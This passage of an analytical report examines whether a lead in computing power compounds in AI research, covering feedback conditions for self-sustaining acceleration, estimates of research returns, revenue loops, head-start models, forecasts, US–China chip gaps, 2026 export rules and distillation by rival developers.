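A small experiment with Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, correctly predicted the result of a large one. Small tests are also reliable for improvements that save the same proportion of computing power at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that researchers could keep improving models through such methods even if the world's computing power stopped growing. Progress might be slow, though, because most known methods of this kind have brought only small gains.

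Small experiments can also mislead. The 2020 rule for spending a training budget was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. It worked about as well as the Chinchilla rule within the range originally tested, and the two diverged only in larger runs. A method that helps only at large scale may do little for a small model or even make it worse, so a lab with few chips might discard it.

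Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a method at several small sizes to see whether its advantage grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did this with tiny models. The Transformer was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in the less demanding of two comparisons and 29 times as efficient in the more demanding one. The paper warns that important methods are hard to identify without large experiments, but its own main result came from small ones.

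Whitfill and Wu's model includes this skill as a factor. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size training run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips give them 1,000 times as many useful experiments. The model treats this factor as fixed, so its value does not affect the estimate of σ. But if agents prove better than people at such predictions, the factor would rise as research labour improved, and labour would replace computing power even in the frontier-experiments version. Someone would still have to check the predictions against a few large runs, which only a lab with many chips can carry out.

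### Varying both labour and chips

The trial suggested earlier gives some teams more agents and others more experimental compute. To learn whether labour can replace chips, the company would also need teams with more of both. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, and suggest agents as a cheaper source of labour than people. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

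The managers' answers would probably not settle the question. The table shows how much faster research goes when only labour increases, calculated using the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights on labour and experimental compute.

| Research labour | σ of about 0.7 | σ of 1 | σ of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times as much | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |

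No manager could tell whether doubling the staff would make research 1.38 or 1.47 times as fast. Such differences become clear only when labour increases tenfold or more, which is difficult with people but easy with agents. A company could, for example, give some teams the usual number of agents and others ten times as many, and give half the teams in each group ten times the usual experimental compute.

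The important comparison is between how much extra agents help teams with the usual number of chips and how much they help teams with extra chips. If σ is about 0.7, ten times the labour makes research 2.4 times as fast in a team with the usual number of chips and 4.1 times as fast in a team with ten times as many. If σ is 2.58, it makes research 4.6 times as fast in the first team and 2.2 times as fast in the second. To make this comparison, the company would not need to know wages or chip prices, or to assume that it had spent its money well in the past.

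The trial would measure what current agents can do, which may differ from what human researchers or later models can do. If extra agents only repeated each other's work, labour would look less useful than it could be, so the company would first have to find a reasonable way to organise them.

If every team worked only on small models, labour might replace chips easily in the trial but not in work on the largest models. The company should therefore test each team's best ideas in a training run much larger than the team's own computing budget would allow. This would be the most expensive part of the trial, but it would show how often results from small experiments hold in large models.

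## Whether a lead in computing power compounds

A lab with ten times its rival's chips may do several times as much research, but if both labs' models improve at the same steady rate, the rival stays a fixed number of months behind. A lead in computing power matters far more if it compounds. Research produces better models, which then do more research, and a lab that gains more from each round than its rival pulls further ahead every time.

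The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They ask instead whether AI could produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. AI that doubled the pace of research once, with no further speedup, would not meet this definition.

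### The feedback condition

Call algorithmic efficiency S. Leaving out constants, the improvement in efficiency that a lab finds in a year is

S^a × R^b

where R is research effort, which combines people, agents and experiments. The exponents are elasticities. Existing methods can make new ones easier or harder to find, and a measures the net effect. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so the same research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

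Better AI adds to research effort. If one per cent more capability produces x per cent more research effort, and one per cent more efficiency produces c per cent more capability, then R rises in proportion to S^(x·c). The percentage growth rate of efficiency is the year's improvement divided by S, which is

S^(a + b·x·c − 1)

Progress speeds up if this exponent is above zero, because each gain then makes the next one come faster. As long as a is below 1, the condition is the same as

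b/(1 − a) × x × c > 1

The first term is the return to research, the second is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If the product of the three is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips. AI companies add both every year, so progress can be fast, or even speed up, even when the product is below 1.

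### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, a formula that holds when efficiency grows steadily. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, which makes the return 1. The estimate leaves out the computing power that runs research agents, for which no public data exist. That amount was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

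For the third term, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as e^ECI, so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) counts as the same proportional gain. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, or about 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e (2.72). They assume that better methods work like extra chips, so a method that halves the training compute a model needs is worth as much as doubling the training compute. They admit that this may be wrong if some methods help mainly in large training runs.

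The condition then becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x must be above 0.15. One extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on x, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's recent history. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported the fourfold speed-up described earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent per point. The product is about 0.56, which would make the loop a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

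Other reasonable assumptions change the answer a lot. With the labour elasticity of one third from the first worked example, a fourfold speed-up of the staff makes research only 1.6 times as productive. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate, covering every stage of training, that efficiency rises tenfold a year. The table shows the product under these alternatives.

| Assumptions | Return to research | Research gained per ECI point | Product |
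|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Staff speed-up of 2 instead of 4 | 1 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Speed-up applies to labour only | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold a year, speed-up applies to labour only | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |

Only one of the five products is above 1, and it relies on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. AI progress was probably not self-sustaining over this period, as the main estimate indicates.

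But it is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may add more to research productivity than earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In the October polls at Anthropic, staff reported twice as large a speed-up from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5. If that meant research productivity had doubled, it would meet the condition as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. If the doubling applied only to labour, they would have to be less than 1.5 points apart. The polls are too weak as evidence to settle this. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

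A lab could also meet the condition only temporarily. Suppose that agents can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, but cannot improve the rest. Even if they eliminated the cost of that process, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in tasks that are easy to verify, such as optimising programs, than in everything at once. A lab might then pull far ahead in coding and mathematics while its rivals stayed close in most other work.

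### Diminishing returns after full automation

The condition is simpler if agents do all the research. Research labour then rises in proportion to efficiency, because the same chips can run more agents. If experiments do not hold research back, x × c equals 1, and the condition depends only on the return to research. Economists often call this return r, the number of times efficiency doubles when a lab's total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

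Chan and colleagues cite 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill had to use academic publishing as a stand-in for research effort, which leaves out ideas that one field borrows from another and much of the work inside companies.

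At the average of these estimates, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. This calculation also assumes, as the estimates imply, that twice as many researchers working at once make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers so often duplicate each other's work. With the exponent of 0.5 used earlier for duplication and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly four years and require efficiency to improve about 16-million-fold, compared with a few hundredfold in the faster version.

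Ho and Whitfill's estimates also come from years when experimental compute was growing quickly. If it stopped growing, efficiency gains would provide more research labour but no more chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that research output has an elasticity of about two thirds with respect to experimental compute, which leaves one third for labour. Doubling the labour would then raise research output by only a third of a doubling, so r must be divided by 3. The result is 0.4 to 0.6, which is below 1, so progress would fade. This adjustment ignores the possibility that better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When Ho and Whitfill measured research effort from OpenAI's own computing power and staff instead of publications, r was just under 1 even before the adjustment.

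Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a higher figure. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it in several steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains can pay for smarter models as well as more copies | 2.8 |
| The estimate leaves out improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
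| Experimental compute would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns would worsen as software neared its limits | 1.2 |

In the fourth row, Forethought disagrees with Ho and Whitfill about chips. Forethought reduces r by only a quarter, partly because growth in computing power has not made more of the largest experiments possible. Ho and Whitfill's method would divide r by three, and the next step would then leave it at 0.75. Whether software progress can sustain itself also depends on the same uncertain question about experiments that made it hard to say whether labour can replace chips.

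Forethought treats 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, with computing power held constant, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures reflect both compounding and an initial jump in speed, because the model assumes that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Since Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, an eightfold jump would produce four years of progress in one year even if the pace then stayed constant.

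Tadepalli does not assume full automation, and separates two ways in which AI can add to research. Agents can become more efficient, which means the same chips supply more labour. They can also become more capable, which means they can do more of the tasks. Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for the loop to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress, while a lab that improves only capability has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

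His estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The 95 per cent interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in every input, acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of cases. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Since the model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, 49 per cent is probably too high for a lab whose stock of chips is fixed.

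All these models leave out the limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Trammell thinks this limit could delay a technological explosion, but automated research will probably still produce one.

### Revenue buys more chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips, but a lab with better models can earn more and buy more chips. It can use them to train a better model or to run more agents and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress becomes self-sustaining if the strengths of the research loop and these revenue loops add up to more than 1. Their result assumes that purchases of computing power rise in proportion to revenue.

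They do not quantify the revenue loops, but their sources can be used for a rough illustration. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of this revenue growth, each point would add about 8 per cent to revenue. The loop through training compute would then have a strength of 0.51 (0.078 × 6.5). The loop through agents and experiments would have a strength of 0.34 if computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending.

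Together these come to 0.85, more than the main estimate of 0.56 for the research loop. The total is 1.41, or 1.04 with the lower estimate of 0.19 for the research loop. But some of the growth in revenue must come from customers who are only now adopting AI or learning to use it well. If better models caused only half of the growth, the lower total would be 0.61. The data are not enough to tell whether the total is above 1, but they suggest that revenue could matter as much to a lab's lead as the work of its agents.

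The revenue loop favours whichever lab already sells more, and it increases the lead in chips itself. It is slower than the research loop because new chips and data centres take time to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. One company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if all the companies try to, the price will rise until factories can make more. Investors also fund much of the companies' spending based on their expectations, so a lab with little revenue can keep up for as long as investors believe in it.

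In the economy as a whole, higher output can pay for more research of every kind. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this effect with links between fields of research, such as better chips helping software. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent infinite growth in the model if automation advances fast enough.

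Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that AI progress could keep accelerating through each of three feedback loops alone: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology, and 80 per cent for making more chips. The last figure is probably highest partly because making more of an existing chip needs no new ideas. The loops most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest, and they depend on physical equipment.

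### An early start against more chips

A lab with fewer chips may have good research agents before its larger rival does. Its early start may make up for having fewer chips if the software loop is strong enough. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models the loop with computing power as a separate factor, so an early start can be compared with a lead in chips.

Take labs A and B from the earlier examples, and suppose that agents do all the research at both, each lab's stock of chips is fixed, and neither can copy the other. The numbers are again an illustration. Leaving out constants, the yearly growth rate of efficiency is

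R^0.5 ÷ S^0.25

The exponent of 0.5 allows for duplicated research, and S^0.25 allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If research needs only labour, R is K × S, the chips that run agents multiplied by their efficiency, and r is 2, slightly above Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate. If research also needs experiments, R is (K × S)^(1/3) × E^(2/3), and r falls to two thirds. In both cases, lab B's efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table shows how long B needs to become 1,000 times as efficient, and how much earlier than A it must start to get there first.

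| | Software sustains acceleration (r = 2) | Experiments limit research (r = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Time B needs | 3.0 years | 8.5 years |
| Head start B needs if A has 1.5 times its chips | 7 months | 19 months |
| Head start B needs if A has twice its chips | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| Head start B needs if A has ten times its chips | 2.0 years | 5.8 years |

By the end, B is progressing 5.6 times as fast as at the start in the first column and about half as fast as at the start in the second. An early start is worth much more in the first column. There, a four-month lead, about the gap between the best closed and open models, would let B beat a rival with up to 27 per cent more chips, compared with up to 8 per cent more in the second column.

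The gap between the labs can also widen or narrow over time. Suppose they have equal numbers of chips and B starts four months earlier. If software sustains acceleration, B is 1.5 times as efficient as A when A starts, and 5 times as efficient by the time B reaches its thousandfold gain. If experiments limit research, B's advantage shrinks from 1.4 times to 1.2 times. Ord expects a strong loop to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

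But if A has ten times as many chips, B needs a head start of about two years to make up for it, even when the loop is strong, because chips also speed up the loop. A shorter head start can outweigh only a moderate difference in chips. If experiments limit research, the lab with more chips keeps its advantage but benefits less from it. Even with ten times B's chips, A needs 2.7 years for a gain that would take 11 months if the loop were strong.

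The illustration would favour B more if labs quickly ran out of ways to use extra agents, because A's additional chips would then add less. It would favour A more if the best methods needed large experiments. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the methods that improve models most at large scale also need the most computing power to discover and validate.

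Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which better methods help only as long as a lab has enough training compute to use them. Capability could then never exceed the square of training compute, so a lab with ten times the compute would have a ceiling 100 times as high. B could not exceed its own ceiling no matter how early it started. They also suggest this version may be wrong, because researchers may have found methods for large training runs only because they expected to have more chips every year. A lab that knew it would never get more might look for methods that work in small runs, as some university researchers do now.

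Each round of the loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He points out that if it stays fixed, progress cannot become infinitely fast, however large each improvement is. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a lead of four months may be little more than one generation. A lab can shorten the generation time by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by using its efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests that training runs and experiments could keep getting faster in this way. A lab with more chips may also be able to train faster, although some steps of training have to wait for earlier ones.

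Copying would keep the trailing lab within a few months of the leader, but when progress is fast, a few months can mean a large difference in capability. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it beforehand. They add that the spread of technology could prevent such an outcome.

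### Forecasts

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They answered before agents wrote most of the code at AI companies, so they might give higher figures now. METR later found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, which is some reason to expect higher figures, but this finding concerns one company's benchmark scores rather than effective compute.

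In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic, which sells AI systems, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. This is compatible with a low chance of self-sustaining acceleration, because agents could do all the work of building the next model and progress could still slow down if r were below 1.

OpenAI has set itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but it has not given a probability of meeting that target. Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extending METR's trend in time horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling about every three months, then by mid-2028 agents could complete AI research projects that take people several months. They call this extrapolation tentative. It assumes that success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to real projects, and OpenAI's records of its own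 agents give some reason to doubt that.

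## Who holds the computing power, and what the lead has bought

The value of an advantage in computing power depends on how large it is and how much of it the owner can use for research. Governments worry most about the gap between the United States and China. Estimates of that gap range from threefold to almost fiftyfold, mostly because they measure different things. It has given American developers a smaller lead than one might expect. In 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

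### How large the gap is

The smallest estimate comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. China's total consists of 2.7 million chips that American companies weakened to comply with export rules and 1.9 million from the Chinese company Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

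Counting chips makes the gap look too small, because many of China's chips are slow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, with the combined raw speed of only 224,000 H100s. However, the H20 has unusually fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one, and ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than the H100 for running models. Comparing raw speed therefore understates how many research agents China's chips could run.

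Measured by raw speed, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent, and Google alone owned about a quarter. This estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

ChinaTalk tries to include them. It puts the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these are foreign chips that China bought legally, 450,000 are smuggled, 900,000 are Chinese-made and just over a million are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The total is about 14 per cent of the world's supply. A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing power that China's AI companies seem to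 need, and reached almost the same number. This gives the estimate some support, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the second method involved even more guesswork than the first.

Smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power at the time would have been smuggled. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on reported cases and one on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The reported cases, taken from indictments and press investigations, came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The paper adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent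 of all smuggling.

The largest estimate covers only chips made in 2026. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power from these chips as China. The higher figure assumes that American companies make full use of a feature of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips that speeds up calculation by using less precise numbers. According to the summary, selling China unlimited numbers of the H200, an older NVIDIA chip, would shrink the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The detailed results give 1.3 to 4.0 times without the Blackwell feature and 2.1 to 6.7 times with it, so the summary's 1.2 may be slightly off.

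| Estimate | What it measures | American advantage | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 (projected) | 3 times | Chip speed, smuggled and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk, with Epoch AI's figure for the five American companies | H100-equivalents, about the end of 2025 | 5 times | Other American owners, chips that have failed |
| Epoch AI | Share of world computing power owned, end of 2025 | 14 times | Smuggled and rented chips |
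| IFP | Computing power of chips made in 2026 | 21 to 49 times | Exports and smuggling, chips made earlier |

The second row is probably the best guide to what each country could use at the start of 2026, but new production quickly changes the total. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old. If China's new supply stays as small as IFP expects, the fivefold gap will grow.

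### What one developer can use

National totals are a poor guide to research because no single laboratory has a whole country's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
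| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6 million, less than a third of the world's supply. To match OpenAI, a Chinese developer would have needed more than 60 per cent of the computing power available to China.

But OpenAI could not use all its chips for research, because it had about a billion users to serve. In 2025 it split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers, which would leave about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. A Chinese laboratory with no customers could have matched that with just under a third of China's supply. CSIS therefore argues that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one laboratory. It believes China could already assemble 100,000 chips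 for a training run, as xAI had done in Memphis.

Concentrating a third of the country's supply would be much harder. Competing companies own the chips and need them for their own customers, and the chips are of many kinds. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, and NVIDIA would not repair smuggled chips. OpenAI's computing power is also growing about fourfold a year, so a laboratory that matched it once would have to keep finding more chips to keep up. CSIS itself expects that combining chips from many different sources will fail once a single model needs millions of them, which it thinks could happen by 2030.

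### Export rules up to December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on the way.

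American officials approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and a comparable chip from AMD, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so the approved chips could have increased China's computing power by roughly 30 per cent.

Few of the H200s arrived. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large Chinese internet companies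 had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. So for much of 2026 the Chinese government limited these imports more than the American government did, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. On 17 November NVIDIA announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, without explaining why.

The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on renting chips. Until then, a Chinese company could legally use chips that it could not legally buy, as long as they stayed outside China. The Korea Times cites a report that Chinese companies lease about 65 per cent of the data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's earlier view that distance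 would probably rule out large training runs on such chips seems to have been wrong.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them to such a company. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, unless the user is American, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to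 obtain a licence. Its full effect will therefore not be visible before mid-February 2027.

The limit is low enough to prevent a large training run, which needs many connected chips. It may be less effective against research agents, because they can work in separate places. At the low end of the earlier token estimates, 750 H100s could generate about 16 billion tokens a day, so they would take around eight days to produce the 130 billion used for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A stronger model would take longer. The rule adds up data centres that share work, so a company that spread one project over several small sites might still break it, but regulators would have to detect that the sites were working together.

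On 30 November NVIDIA said it would apply the rule worldwide and require some foreign cloud companies to use a tool that checks the location of their chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The announcement came a day before lawmakers were due to question NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China through Megaspeed, a customer under American investigation.

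### How developers with few chips keep up

The four-month lag is the strongest evidence against the argument that more computing power brings a large lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If computing power alone determined the size of a lead, developers like these should be much further behind.

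Part of the explanation is that training the final model takes a small share of a leading company's computing power. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for customers in 2025, and in 2024 about a tenth of its research spending on computing went to final training runs. If both shares held for a company with a million chips, it would use the equivalent of 50,000 for final runs. A rival with 100,000 chips could match that with half of its chips if it could skip most of the experiments the leader ran to work out what to do.

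Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with few chips might get more out of them, and whether each helps that developer more than it helps one with many chips. If a method makes both developers twice as efficient, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power.

Inventing better methods does not pass this test. Companies with a lot of computing power developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Richer companies can run more experiments, and they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scarcity may still push developers to take risks on efficient designs, and the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), says Chinese companies have responded to export restrictions with their own innovations.

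Copying methods helps a follower catch up, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their models. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would have moved on by then. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed most of their research costs.

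A developer that is behind can learn from a stronger developer's released model, while the leader has little to learn from a weaker one. The follower collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, a practice usually called distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this.

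The savings from distillation are hard to measure. The open model OLMo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several methods behind that result. Distillation also works less well for small models. Among models trained on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a test of difficult science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for R1 itself. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

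A rough calculation suggests that this guess is about right. Suppose that the training compute of leading models grows fourfold a year, that everyone has the same methods, and that these improve by a factor of g a year. A rival with a tenth of the computing power is then behind the leader by

log 10 ÷ log(4g) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Lag with a tenth of the computing power | Gap that would produce a four-month lag | What other routes must supply |
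|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 months | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |
| 10 times | 7.5 months | 3.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 60 times | 5 months | 6.2 times | 1.6 times |

If efficiency triples each year, a rival four months behind performs as if it had 1/2.3 of the leader's computing power, though it has only a tenth. A several-fold gain from distillation could explain most of the remaining factor of 4.4. A follower can also spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs, as MiniMax seems to.

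The table oversimplifies by treating capability as a direct result of training compute. The real lag may also be longer than four months, because distilled models tend to do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. Still, the numbers show that the lag can be short even if chips matter a great deal. Rivals benefit both from what the leader pays to discover and from the access it sells to the resulting models.

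The four-month figure is also weak evidence about automated research, because it compares finished models, not how much research each company can do, and the developers of those models relied largely on people for ideas. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought research agents gave the richest companies a perhaps noticeable but not decisive advantage, and expected this to change within a few years. If it does, the lag should grow even if the gap in chips stays the same. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has already said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

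### If the best research agents are never released

All of this copying depends on what the leaders reveal. Epoch AI notes that the leaders could keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. They already keep some models to themselves. OpenAI produced its October mathematics papers with an unreleased model, and Anthropic's staff work with models that nobody else can use.

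If a company used each model for three months before releasing it, its rivals would start later. The measured lag between released models would still be four months, but the real lag would be seven. If the company never released its research agents, distillation would stop, and the lag in the first row of the table would rise from four months towards 11.

Methods might spread more slowly too. Companies now learn about each other's methods when researchers publish, talk or change jobs. If agents made most of the discoveries, fewer people would know about them. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that companies already consider such knowledge worth protecting. If methods were not shared, the calculation above would no longer hold, and the lag could keep growing.

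However, a company that withholds its best model loses sales to rivals with slightly worse ones, which leaves it less money for chips. Selling an older model and keeping the newest for research costs less and seems more likely. A research agent is also a file, so somebody could steal it. The thief would immediately have the leader's best research agent, but not the chips to run many copies of it.

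Developers with few chips can also run agents, perhaps open ones a few months behind the best. These could help them reconstruct a leader's methods from small clues. But by Epoch AI's test, agents favour developers with more chips, who can run more of them. Research agents are therefore likely to make it harder for developers with few chips to keep up, unless the leaders keep releasing what their agents produce.

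### Denying chips or selling them

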